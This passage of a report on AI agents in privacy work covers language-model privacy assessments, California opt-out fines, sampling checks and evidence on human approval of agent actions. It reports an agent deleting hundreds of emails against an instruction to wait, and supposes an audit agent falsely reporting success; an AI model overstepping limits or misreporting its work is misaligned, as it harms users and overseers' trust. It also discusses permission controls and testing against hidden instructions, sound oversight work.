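For the random baseline, the researchers compared each agency's assessment with one for a different, randomly chosen system. Someone who copied an old assessment and changed the title could therefore expect the baseline score of 0.19. All the models scored higher, so they were responding to the particular system. But the best one still missed more than half the risks the agencies had listed.

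Across all five models, the miss rate was 30.5% for risks of security failures and unauthorised access, the most common topic, but 91.2% for barriers to people seeing, correcting or challenging their data. If an assessment of the supermarket cameras had the same weakness, it would probably warn that a hacker could steal the images but not that a 30-year-old mistaken for 16 has no way to challenge the result.

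Zheng and colleagues suggest that models handle commonly defined security problems better than risks that depend on a particular system. The test's design may also explain part of the gap. None of the eight headings covers people's rights, and the sorting instructions excluded a person's right to see their own record from "recipients". A passage explaining how people can correct their data may therefore never have reached the models. If so, a company can fix part of the problem simply by adding a question about correction and complaints to its form.

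### What the scores leave open

The benchmark probably understates the models' performance in some ways. If a model identifies a real risk that the agency overlooked, the scoring counts it as an error. Agencies listed about six risks per assessment on average, so a model that found all six and added four other valid ones would have perfect recall but 60% precision, for an F1 of 0.75. The ten-item limit also lowers scores, because agencies listed more than eleven mitigations on average and no model could match them all in the longer documents.

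The researchers did not have a second expert assess the same systems, so nobody knows what a good score is. Two privacy officers assessing the supermarket cameras separately would not write identical lists either. A model's score of 0.40 would be respectable if experts scored 0.50 against each other, but poor if they scored 0.90.

The models were also small. Four were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the fifth was the reduced version of GPT-5.4. Much stronger models are available in late 2026, but no published study appears to have tested them on these assessments. Zheng and colleagues argue that larger models alone will not solve the problem. Their evidence is that moving from the 7-billion to the 14-billion Qwen model raised F1 for risks by 0.10 with a plain prompt but only 0.03 with step-by-step reasoning. This comparison is a narrow basis for predicting how a far larger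 model would perform. Their conclusion that current models are "not yet suitable for automating formal PIAs" is sound for the models they tested.

### Privy

In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a different use of language models, in which a person writes the assessment and the model makes suggestions. Hao-Ping Lee worked on both projects. The team recruited 24 designers and developers of AI products who were not privacy experts. Twelve used a version of Privy with GPT-4.1, and the other twelve used a structured document with the same steps but no AI.

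Each person assessed an imaginary product, either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a tool for choosing who sees a social media post. Participants thought through how people might use or misuse the product, picked the three most important risks from a list of twelve types, and proposed ways to reduce them. They had 25 minutes for the risks and 15 for the mitigations. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results on a scale from 1 to 6, without knowing which version each person had used.

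| Experts' average rating | With the language model | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| Risks are severe | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| Plan addresses the risks | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| Plan is specific to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| Plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

The model raised every rating by about one point or more. Plans remained weaker than the descriptions of risks, and a score of 4 means only that the expert slightly agreed. Participants judged their own work more favorably than the experts did. They considered their plans effective against 78% of the risks, while the experts' average rating on the same question, across both versions, was 3.86.

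Users rated the two versions almost equally easy to use, at 76.0 and 75.6 out of 100, and found them similarly useful. A company therefore needs experts to read the assessments, because it can't judge such a tool by asking staff whether they like it.

This was a small study of short exercises on invented products. The experts rated what the reports contained but did not count omissions, so a report that described three risks well could score highly while missing a fourth. The study also did not test the model working alone, so it can't show how much the people contributed.

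### Helping a person and replacing one

The two studies' findings are compatible because they measured different things. The models in *PIA-Bench* had to reproduce an agency's list, while the people using Privy had to choose three risks and describe them well. When a model works alone, its bad suggestions stay in the assessment, but a person can discard them in seconds. One participant dismissed the suggestion to "obtain consent" as too obvious to deserve credit.

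Missing risks are harder to correct, and it matters whether the person lists risks before seeing the model's list. Suppose a person working alone finds half the relevant risks and the model finds 42%, as GPT-5.4-mini did. If the person writes a list first and then adds the model's, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.50 × 0.58 = 29% of the risks and find 71%. If the person only corrects the model's list and adds nothing, they find at most 42%.

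The models found 8.8% of the risks about access and correction. Having reviewers work separately would raise the share found to 54%, while having them only correct the model's list would leave it unchanged. Real reviewers will add some risks of their own, but they may also stop looking once they see a plausible list. Some Privy users worried about this, and one deliberately wrote down ideas before reading the model's. Another warned that less experienced colleagues might accept whatever the tool proposed.

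The person also needs some power over the product. Participants told Lee and colleagues that they could raise a risk but leadership would decide whether to act on it. One developer said such a report would never reach leadership, because nobody wants to admit they missed something. Even if Privy's results carry over to Meta's product teams, they are evidence only that AI helps non-experts write better assessments, not that non-experts can approve their own.

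### Which parts an agent can fill in

An impact assessment contains both facts and judgements, so one category for the whole document would be too crude. An agent can draft the factual parts from design documents, code and the record of processing, and link each statement to its source. Judgements about risk need more human work, especially where the models did badly.

| Part of the assessment | Category | Rule |
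|---|---|---|
| Describe the data, purpose, recipients and storage period | Autonomous | Draft only, with a source for every entry |
| Add a standard requirement, such as a deletion deadline | Autonomous | A written rule matches the facts |
| Waive a requirement | Approval | The approver records the reason |
| Complete the list of risks | Approval | A privacy specialist writes a list before seeing the agent's |
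| Assess access, correction and complaints | Escalation | A person writes this part |
| Choose safeguards | Approval | The agent may suggest several, including ones the team would rather avoid |
| Raise a product's risk level | Autonomous | Any sign of a higher risk |
| Confirm or lower a product's risk level | Approval | The approver works outside the product team |
| Handle a sensitive or new kind of product | Escalation | Children, health, finance, biometrics, or a use of data nobody has reviewed |
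| Resolve missing or conflicting facts | Escalation | For example, the form and the code disagree |
| Accept the remaining risk | Escalation | A manager with authority to stop the launch decides |

The agent may raise a risk level by itself because an overly high rating leads only to an unnecessary review, while an overly low one can let a dangerous product launch. Once the company has enough expert-checked cases of a narrow type of change, such as new wording on a page that collects no additional data, the agent could classify changes of that type as low-risk without approval.

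When the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a DPIA, the organisation must also seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, it must consult the regulator before the processing starts. An agent can prepare the documents for both steps.

For the supermarket cameras, the agent could draft the description from the supplier's manual and find nothing in it about how long the cameras keep images. It would escalate that gap, as well as the whole product, because the cameras record children. A privacy specialist would write down the risks, compare them with the agent's list, and decide what happens when the camera misjudges someone's age. The answer might be a button that calls staff, who can check the shopper's identity card without storing anything.

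## California's opt-out cases and the monitoring of unattended automation

Since 2025, California's privacy regulator has fined a series of companies whose opt-out tools failed or obstructed people. The tools were web forms, cookie banners and tracking code rather than AI agents, but the cases are useful for planning agents because each company automated a simple task, did not check it properly and was held responsible for the result. Recording an opt-out looks ideal for autonomous action because it is simple and staff can easily reverse an opt-out applied by mistake, but these cases suggest that it still needs monitoring.

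The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people tell a business to stop selling their data or sharing it for advertising that follows them across websites. They can use a link or form on the business's site, or set their browser to send an opt-out signal to every site they visit. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) can fine businesses that ignore these requests.

### Todd Snyder's vanishing banner

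In May 2025, the menswear retailer Todd Snyder agreed to pay $345,178 after its opt-out tool failed for 40 days starting in late 2023, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *California Privacy Agency Continues Enforcement Spree with Todd Snyder Settlement*. When visitors clicked the link to change their cookie settings, a banner appeared and vanished at once, so they could not opt out. The site also did not process opt-out signals from browsers. A business has 15 business days to act on an opt-out, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Fines Clothing Retailer $345,000* (2025), and the failure lasted about 28 business days.

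An outside vendor supplied Todd Snyder's privacy portal. The agency blamed the retailer for relying on third-party tools without checking that they worked, according to Privacy Daily's *Menswear Retailer Fine Shows Calif. Privacy Agency 'Looking Beyond Surface Compliance'* (2025). The law firm Mintz (2025) concludes that businesses remain responsible for compliance even when such products don't work. A business that buys a privacy agent should expect the same treatment.

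The portal also asked people for a photograph of themselves with an identity document, even if they only wanted to opt out. Privacy Security Academy's *Summary of 2025 State AG Privacy Enforcement Actions* (2025) reports that the settlement required Todd Snyder to drop identity checks for opt-outs and monitor whether its opt-out tools work.

### Honda's eight fields

Two months earlier, Honda had agreed to pay $632,500. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) describes a single web form for five kinds of request, from deleting data to opting out of its sale. Everyone had to fill in at least eight fields, including a full address, an email address and a phone number. Honda generally needed only two pieces of information to find someone in its database.

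California lets a business verify people's identity before disclosing, correcting or deleting their data, but not before honouring an opt-out. According to the order, this is because an impostor who opts a stranger out does little or no harm.

Between 1 July and 23 September 2023, Honda demanded too much information from at least 119 people and refused at least 20 requests because of its identity check. It also made at least 14 people confirm personally that they had authorised someone else to opt out for them, which the rules forbid.

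These 153 people account for $382,500 of the fine. Burstein, Hutnik and colleagues (2025) calculate that this is $2,500 each, the maximum for an unintentional violation, and note that the order doesn't explain the other $250,000. In *Honda Settles With CPPA Over Privacy Violations* (2025), the California Privacy Protection Agency stressed that it counts fines per violation. At $2,500 per violation, an agent that applied one wrong instruction to 2,000 opt-outs could expose its owner to a $5 million fine.

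Honda also used a cookie tool from the vendor OneTrust. Visitors needed two clicks to turn advertising cookies off but only one to turn them back on, which the agency considered an unequal choice. The order required Honda to add a "Reject All" button, separate the opt-out form from the others and have a user-experience designer evaluate the process. It imposes no duties on OneTrust.

Unlike Todd Snyder's banner, Honda's form may have worked as Honda intended. A technician who checked only whether people could submit it would have found nothing wrong.

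Honda did not admit liability. Neither did Todd Snyder or Tractor Supply, a retailer that settled later that year, according to *Lessons Learned from 2025 CalPrivacy Enforcement* (Muggli and Sandhu, 2026). The findings therefore show how the agency interprets the law, but no court has tested them in these cases.

### Opt-outs that never reached the trackers

Several companies that settled in 2026 had accepted people's choices on screen, but their underlying systems continued as before. De La Torre (2026) reports in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* that the agency saw a Meta pixel, a piece of code that reports a visit to Meta, triggered by the "Decline All" button on a website of the vehicle maker Polaris. Polaris settled for $910,986.

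FedEx agreed to pay a $2.975 million fine. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) reports that the company's cookie controls did not work properly and that its web form for privacy requests did not cover online trackers. Customers could therefore complete the form correctly and still be tracked online.

The law firm White & Case reports that PlayOn Sports, which sells tickets for school sports, paid $1.10 million because it offered no effective way to opt out. In what appears to be the same case, Alston & Bird describes a company that gave people a phone number and an email address for opting out but allegedly kept selling the data of those who used them.

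Disney paid $2.75 million in a settlement with California's attorney general because an opt-out made on one device or streaming service did not carry over to the others on the same account, according to the law firm Lowenstein (2026). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) specifies that a browser's opt-out signal must apply to the browser or device, to any profile the business associates with it and, if the business knows who the person is, to that person.

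Businesses also still commonly asked for too much information when people opted out. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports a settlement with an Iowa firm that allegedly asked for unnecessary information before honouring an opt-out.

The California Privacy Protection Agency now tells companies how to monitor their tools. In November 2026, Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million for ignoring browser signals and making opt-outs needlessly difficult. The agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) describes quarterly tests on the live site and the developers' private copy, across different browsers and phones. Hertz must also list its trackers every quarter and review each new one before adding it.

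### An owner, test requests and alarms

Suppose the shoe shop lets an agent handle opt-outs that arrive by email. The agent reads each message, finds the customer, changes her advertising setting and passes the change to the shop's advertising partners. Nobody reviews these actions before they happen, so the shop needs other ways to find out when they go wrong.

The owner named in the agent's scope should receive the alarms and have the authority to switch the agent off. The vendor can repair a fault but can't be the owner, because the shop pays the fine. In Tractor Supply's case, the agency made the responsibility personal by requiring an officer or director to sign certificates of compliance for four years, according to Mondaq.

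The owner should arrange tests in which an invented customer opts out and software follows the request through to its final effect. For the email agent, the software checks that the customer's setting changed and that every partner received the change. For a cookie banner, the software clicks "decline" and then inspects the traffic leaving the browser, because at Polaris that click triggered the tracker. Each test also needs a limit on how much information the shop may ask the customer for. Honda's form would pass a test that only checks whether a request goes through, but would fail one that allows no more than two fields.

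The agency's quarterly tests are too infrequent to catch a fault like Todd Snyder's reliably. If tests run every 91 days, there is only a 44% chance that one falls within a 40-day fault that starts at a random moment. A daily test would find a complete failure within a day, and it takes almost no effort to run once someone has written it.

Alarms for unusual request volumes can catch faults that the tests don't cover. A sudden rise may mean that a bot is sending requests or that the agent is misclassifying ordinary complaints as opt-outs. A fall to zero is more worrying, because a broken tool's own log shows no sign of the fault. If requests arrive independently and the shop expects *m* of them in a given period, the chance of receiving none is e⁻ᵐ. For *m* = 5, that is 0.7%, so the shop can set the alarm to sound when no requests arrive in the time it would normally receive five.

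A shop with one opt-out a day would then notice a failure after five days, and a shop with one a week would notice after five weeks, almost as long as Todd Snyder's tool was broken. A small company should therefore rely on test requests instead. The normal volume will also rise from January 2027, when California will require browsers to offer an easy opt-out signal. A shop that keeps its old baseline may miss a partial failure hidden by the increase.

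The checks catch different faults, as three of the Californian cases illustrate.

| Check | Banner that vanishes | Form that asks too much | "Decline All" that starts a tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on zero requests | Yes, if volumes are high enough | No, because most requests still arrive | No, because people still click the button |
| Test request | Yes | Only if the test limits the questions | Only if the test inspects the traffic |
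| Random sample of completed cases | No, because failed attempts leave no case | Only if the reviewer questions the rule | Only if the reviewer checks the trackers |

### How many cases to sample

Fixed software usually fails the same way under the same conditions, so a single test can reveal the fault. An agent may handle 99 emails correctly and misread the hundredth because the customer phrased it oddly, so its owner also has to check a random sample of finished cases.

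If the agent gets a share *p* of its cases wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The owner wants the error rate at which such a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *n* × *p* must be about 3, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the owner checks 300 cases and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If they check only 30 and find none, they can be equally confident only that the rate is below 10%. At two minutes per case, checking 300 takes ten hours, which is manageable for a shop that handles thousands of opt-outs. A shop that handles 200 a year could check them all.

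The rule applies only if the sample contains no errors. A single error among 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the owner would need to extend the sample to about 475 cases, with no further errors, to get it below 1%. Discarding the bad case and starting again until a sample has no errors would make the result invalid.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice only 80% of them, the owner needs 375 apparently clean cases instead of 300. The sample describes the agent as it was when it handled those cases, so if the vendor changes the model in June, a clean sample from May is weak evidence about July.

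As with the audits of Meta's automated decisions, a random sample can easily miss rare, severe errors. Suppose the agent mistakes "stop using my data" for a deletion request once in 5,000 emails and erases the customer's account. A sample of 300 emails has a 6% chance of including such an error. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the shop would need to check 30,000 emails with no such error, perhaps more than it will ever handle.

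The owner should therefore add cases aimed at these errors to the agent's golden tests, which the AEPD suggests repeating after every change. They could include twenty ambiguous ways of asking the shop to stop using data, two customers with the same name, and an email with a hidden instruction. Passing these tests doesn't establish an error rate, because the owner chose the cases, but a failure reveals a fault that random sampling would probably miss. An even better remedy for the deletion error is to give the opt-out agent no tool for deleting accounts.

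### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

A shop that switches off a faulty opt-out agent should also be able to stop sharing data with advertisers, for everyone if necessary, until the opt-outs work again, because the advertising trackers may keep running without the agent. In November 2026, the agency required the clothing retailer Filson to stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising technology companies within 30 days. Filson may not resume until it can certify that it meets detailed obligations, including audits and tests. It also paid $217,987, a sum the agency set after Filson showed that it could not afford a fine of several million dollars.

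Ordinary software can trigger this stop without approval when a test request fails, since a false alarm costs the shop some advertising revenue but exposes nobody's data. The owner should approve any restart. Until then, a person has to work through the waiting emails, because the 15-day limit still applies.

The shop can make the agent's work reversible by storing each customer's previous setting with the case number, the time and the agent's version. If an update on Tuesday makes the agent opt out the wrong customers, staff can find every change it has made since then and restore the old settings. They should first exclude anyone who has since opted out another way.

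A missed opt-out is harder to repair. The shop can apply it late and ask its partners to delete the data they received, but it can't undo an advertiser's past use of a profile. Sampling should therefore include emails the agent classified as something else, as well as the opt-outs it processed.

### Using an agent to test the portal

An AI agent could also do some of the monitoring. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) built an agent that looked for dark patterns in how data brokers, firms that trade in personal data, handle access requests. Dark patterns are designs that mislead people or obstruct their choices, such as a privacy policy that promises an email address for requests but doesn't give one.

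The researchers took 475 website links from California's register of data brokers and removed 19 that did not load, leaving 456 sites. For a random 100 of these, a person in California went through the request process with their own data, recording the screen and commenting aloud. Annotators then judged whether each design broke reasonable expectations of clarity and simplicity and, if so, how it impaired the person's request. The researchers tested several ways of instructing the agent against these annotations, then ran the best version on the remaining sites.

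The agent had to find the request page, explore the form, save evidence such as web addresses and on-screen text, and name any dark patterns. On the annotated sites, the best version detected several kinds of obstruction well and usually explained them correctly. Its main weakness was in operating the websites, where unstable browser sessions and security barriers kept it from completing some request processes.

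Sun and colleagues sort the failures by stage. The agent had trouble perceiving how prominent page elements were, so it could overlook that a link was small and pale. It sometimes guessed where to go next. It also got stuck on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, and left forms incomplete. The researchers conclude that such audits still benefit from human oversight when regulation is at stake.

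A company testing its own portal has some advantages over these outside auditors. It can create fictitious customers and let the agent past the CAPTCHA, although a person should then check separately that real customers can solve it. Opt-out forms are also easier to judge than access forms, because an identity check is always wrong on a Californian opt-out but may be either a sensible safeguard or an excessive burden on an access request.

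The company also has to submit a test opt-out request and check its effect in the customer database and the advertising systems. The study did not cover this step because its annotators stopped before submitting their requests, to spare the brokers unnecessary work. A portal like PlayOn's, where people could send opt-outs that allegedly changed nothing, could pass an audit that stops there.

A fixed script is better than an agent for the daily test because it clicks the same link each time and reports a failure if the banner doesn't stay open. If the banner vanished, an agent trying to opt out might email the request to the privacy team instead and report success, which would hide the fault that stops ordinary visitors from opting out.

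The agent is more useful for a monthly inspection of the whole site, where it can detect a new form that asks for a phone number or a policy that contradicts the cookie banner. It can run the inspection and raise an alarm on its own, but only the owner should be able to close the alarm, after looking at the saved evidence. The owner should also inspect some of the pages that the agent passed.

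## Whether human approval catches an agent's mistakes

An opt-out agent can work unattended because staff can reverse most of its mistakes. Nobody can take back a personnel file that a stranger has read, so under the earlier matrices a person must approve the file before it goes out. Approval protects people only if the agent stops to ask and the reviewer notices what is wrong. The evidence that reviewers catch errors is weaker than the common view of human oversight suggests. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, writes that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard.

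### An agent that ignored an instruction to ask

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an AI agent that people use as a personal assistant. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

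The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Yue said her instruction was lost in this step. The cause isn't certain, because she also thought she might have missed a "be proactive" instruction when removing them from the agent's settings.

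A privacy team could make the same mistake by testing its agent on fifty short access requests and then giving it six years of a former employee's email. The tests should include a case as large as the largest one the team expects.

Afterwards, the agent told Yue that it had saved a hard rule in its memory to get explicit approval first. This is a poor fix, because the rule is still text that the model may lose or fail to follow.

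### Approval rules in a prompt and in software

OpenClaw's documentation describes the guardrails in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, as "soft guidance only". Hard enforcement comes from software controls such as tool policies and approvals. By default, however, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on the user's computer without asking for approval. The published accounts don't establish whether such commands removed Yue's emails, so turning on approval prompts might not have saved them.

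Claude Code makes the same distinction. According to Anthropic's documentation, written instructions affect what the model tries to do, while the software controls what it can do. Users write rules that allow an action, require approval first or deny the action. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow permission therefore can't override a broad ban. The decision matrix for Ruth Calder's request works the same way.

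Software rules can also have gaps. If a rule blocks a command by its wording, the agent may be able to run the same program with a differently worded command. A rule that denies a whole tool is safer because it hides the tool from the model.

Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval. Yue's agent needed both kinds of limit. If its email account had let it read and label messages but not delete them, her inbox would have been protected even after the instruction was lost. The shoe shop's agent has no sending tool, so it could not send Calder's file even if it lost all its instructions.

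Permissions can guarantee that a question reaches a person, but they can't make that person read it.

### How often people say yes

Most of the field data come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%.

Experienced users also turn off approval prompts more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Some of this rise may reflect users discovering the auto-approve setting, since Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time.

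Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, though, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean someone caught a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

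Monitoring an agent and intervening when needed suits programming because developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but every successful access request ends with an irreversible action.

A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove that people review badly, as with the refusals that the shop's staff approve. Suppose 1% of prompts are dangerous. A reviewer who catches all of them and rejects 2% of the harmless ones approves about 97% of all prompts. A reviewer who catches none of them and rejects 3% of the harmless ones also approves about 97%.

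Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, but they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Measuring how many mistakes reviewers catch requires showing them proposals known to be wrong.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers worked on programming tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the prompt on screen changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated check that Anthropic wanted to use instead of manual approval blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

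People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but people who approve everything quickly may also be the ones who reach 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the test at random.

Anthropic published the study to support a change to its product, so it had an interest in manual review looking poor. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, which probably affected the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. So did three of the nine, which found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six. The survey suggests that many participants in those six studies had no incentive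 to check the AI's advice.

A privacy officer who knows the case and is accountable for it may therefore catch far more than 13.6% of errors. But privacy errors may be harder to spot than the clearly dangerous command the testers faced. Calder's reviewer, for example, may have to notice two lines about a colleague's depression in 500 emails.

### Experts who receive AI advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals who were free to overrule an AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair"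 model left both out.

Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each reviewed 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Of these professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic AI. The researchers told those with AI advice which version they had, and warned the generic AI group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

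The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The warning did not stop the bias from affecting the final choices.

However, they chose the AI's preferred applicant only about 55% of the time, even when it rated that applicant clearly higher. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

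For actions that need human approval, rejecting at random is almost as bad as agreeing automatically. A reviewer who rejected half of an agent's files at random would catch half of the mistakes, but would also send back half of the correct files. Review is useful only if reviewers reject wrong proposals more often than right ones, so a team should measure both rejection rates.

Unlike privacy reviewers, the professionals in the experiment were paid according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always following either AI, including the discriminatory one. In interviews, participants also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A privacy reviewer could face the same pressure to put the company first if the agent proposed withholding an email in which Calder's manager wrote "I want her gone before the bonus is due". The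 law may require the shop to disclose the email, but the shop would prefer the reviewer to accept the agent's mistake.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a medical experiment, measured how often wrong AI advice replaces a correct judgement. Experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to the same side as the AI's. This corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

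The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate was higher among those in which its advice was wrong. These figures are only descriptive, because too little data remained after filtering to run the planned statistical tests.

### What a low catch rate costs

These studies don't give a single catch rate that a privacy team could use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The earlier cost rule can still show how much the catch rate matters. The table uses the same figures as before: a review costs €20, a misdirected file costs €5,000, and a specialist who takes over the case costs €150 and errs in 0.5% of cases.

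| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Agent acts alone if its error rate is below | Approval is cheapest between | Specialist takes over above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.5% and 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 2% | 2% and 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 2.9% | 2.9% and 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 5%, as late in long sessions | 3.5% | Never | 3.5% |

Human approval is the best choice for most agents when reviewers catch 80% of errors, but for very few when they catch 20%. Suppose the shop sends 1,000 files and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. Reviewing them all costs €20,000. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors stop eight of the ten bad files and prevent €40,000 of harm. If they catch only 20%, they stop two and prevent €10,000, so the shop spends more on the review than it saves, and eight people's files still go to strangers.

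Because the errors are just as harmful as before, the higher threshold is a poor reason to let the agent send files alone and a better reason to improve the review. With an error rate of 1.5%, raising the catch rate from 20% to 80% prevents another €45 of expected harm per file (0.6 × 0.015 × €5,000). The shop could more than triple what it spends on each review and still be better off.

### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

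Asking for fewer approvals is the best-supported remedy, although no experiment in this area has varied the number alone. Testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions, and users rejected plans far more often than single commands. Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, often broad enough to allow almost anything.

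The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic opposes rules requiring approval for every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from fewer such rules, but its data are consistent with the argument.

In Calder's case, the reviewer approves one search plan instead of 200 separate searches. The shop should also leave out any "don't ask again" button for sending files. If a type of approval proves useless, the agent's owner can move it to another category in the matrix, so that a tired reviewer can't remove it.

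### Making errors easier to see

A reviewer can also form a view before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether language models rely too much on other software, and its summary of research on people reports that doing so reduces over-reliance. But the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimate first and still sometimes abandoned a correct one.

Reading all of Calder's emails twice would take a lot of time. The reviewer could instead decide what to hide in twenty emails before seeing the agent's marks, then compare the two sets of decisions. If the reviewer and the agent disagree about several passages, the reviewer should read the rest of the file more closely.

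The evidence for showing the source beside the proposal is more mixed. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on an AI more, but they help when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The approval screen should therefore show the original email with the proposed cut highlighted. The agent's fluent explanation of why the cut is lawful may persuade the reviewer without giving them anything to check.

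Highlighting the agent's proposals helps reviewers spot bad ones, but it does little to help them find what the agent missed. If the agent overlooks a colleague's diagnosis, the diagnosis won't be highlighted, and a reviewer who looks only at the highlights will miss it too. The organization should have reviewers read some unmarked pages in full.

Limits on workload seem sensible, but the evidence doesn't point to a particular limit. In the tissue experiment, time pressure left the rate of automation bias at about 7% but made the resulting errors larger. Anthropic's testers did worse as the number of prompts grew. An organization that gives reviewers plenty of time per file but forty files in a row may still get poor reviews, so it should limit both time pressure and the number of consecutive files. The AEPD's requirement of enough time for every decision addresses only time pressure.

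The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing both. The study didn't test whether either would improve decisions, but giving feedback takes little extra work for a team that already rechecks a sample of approved files.

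### Planted errors and second reviewers

The most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes is to plant some. The shop could add a sick note for an invented colleague to a draft file and record whether the reviewer removes it. Whatever the reviewer decides, software must remove the note before the shop sends the file. The colleague should be fictional because planting a real person's diagnosis would needlessly expose it to another reader.

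A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. An organization with a dozen requests a year could build enough tests from old cases. It should also count how often reviewers reject correct proposals, because otherwise reviewers may learn to pass the test by rejecting everything.

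None of the studies above tested whether planted errors make reviewers more attentive. Anthropic's experiment planted one error per tester to measure performance, so it can't show whether people would have improved with practice.

These studies didn't test a second human reviewer, so the evidence for one is no better. The earlier calculation for double review assumed that the second person's misses were independent of the first person's. Anthropic's results give some reason to doubt this, although they compare a person with software. The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. If the misses were independent, the testers would have caught about sixteen, so the commands the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

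The software alone had a catch rate of 89.0%, compared with 13.6% for the testers alone. Combining them would have raised the rate to only 89.6%. A team with one human reviewer may therefore gain more from an automatic check than from a second person.

The check should focus on things software can compare, such as whether the delivery address matches the confirmed one or whether a name meant to be hidden still appears in the file. Anthropic's 89% figure applies to dangerous commands, and is weak evidence about disclosures. Where the law requires meaningful human involvement, the software can support the reviewer but can't replace them.

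### Approval as an excuse

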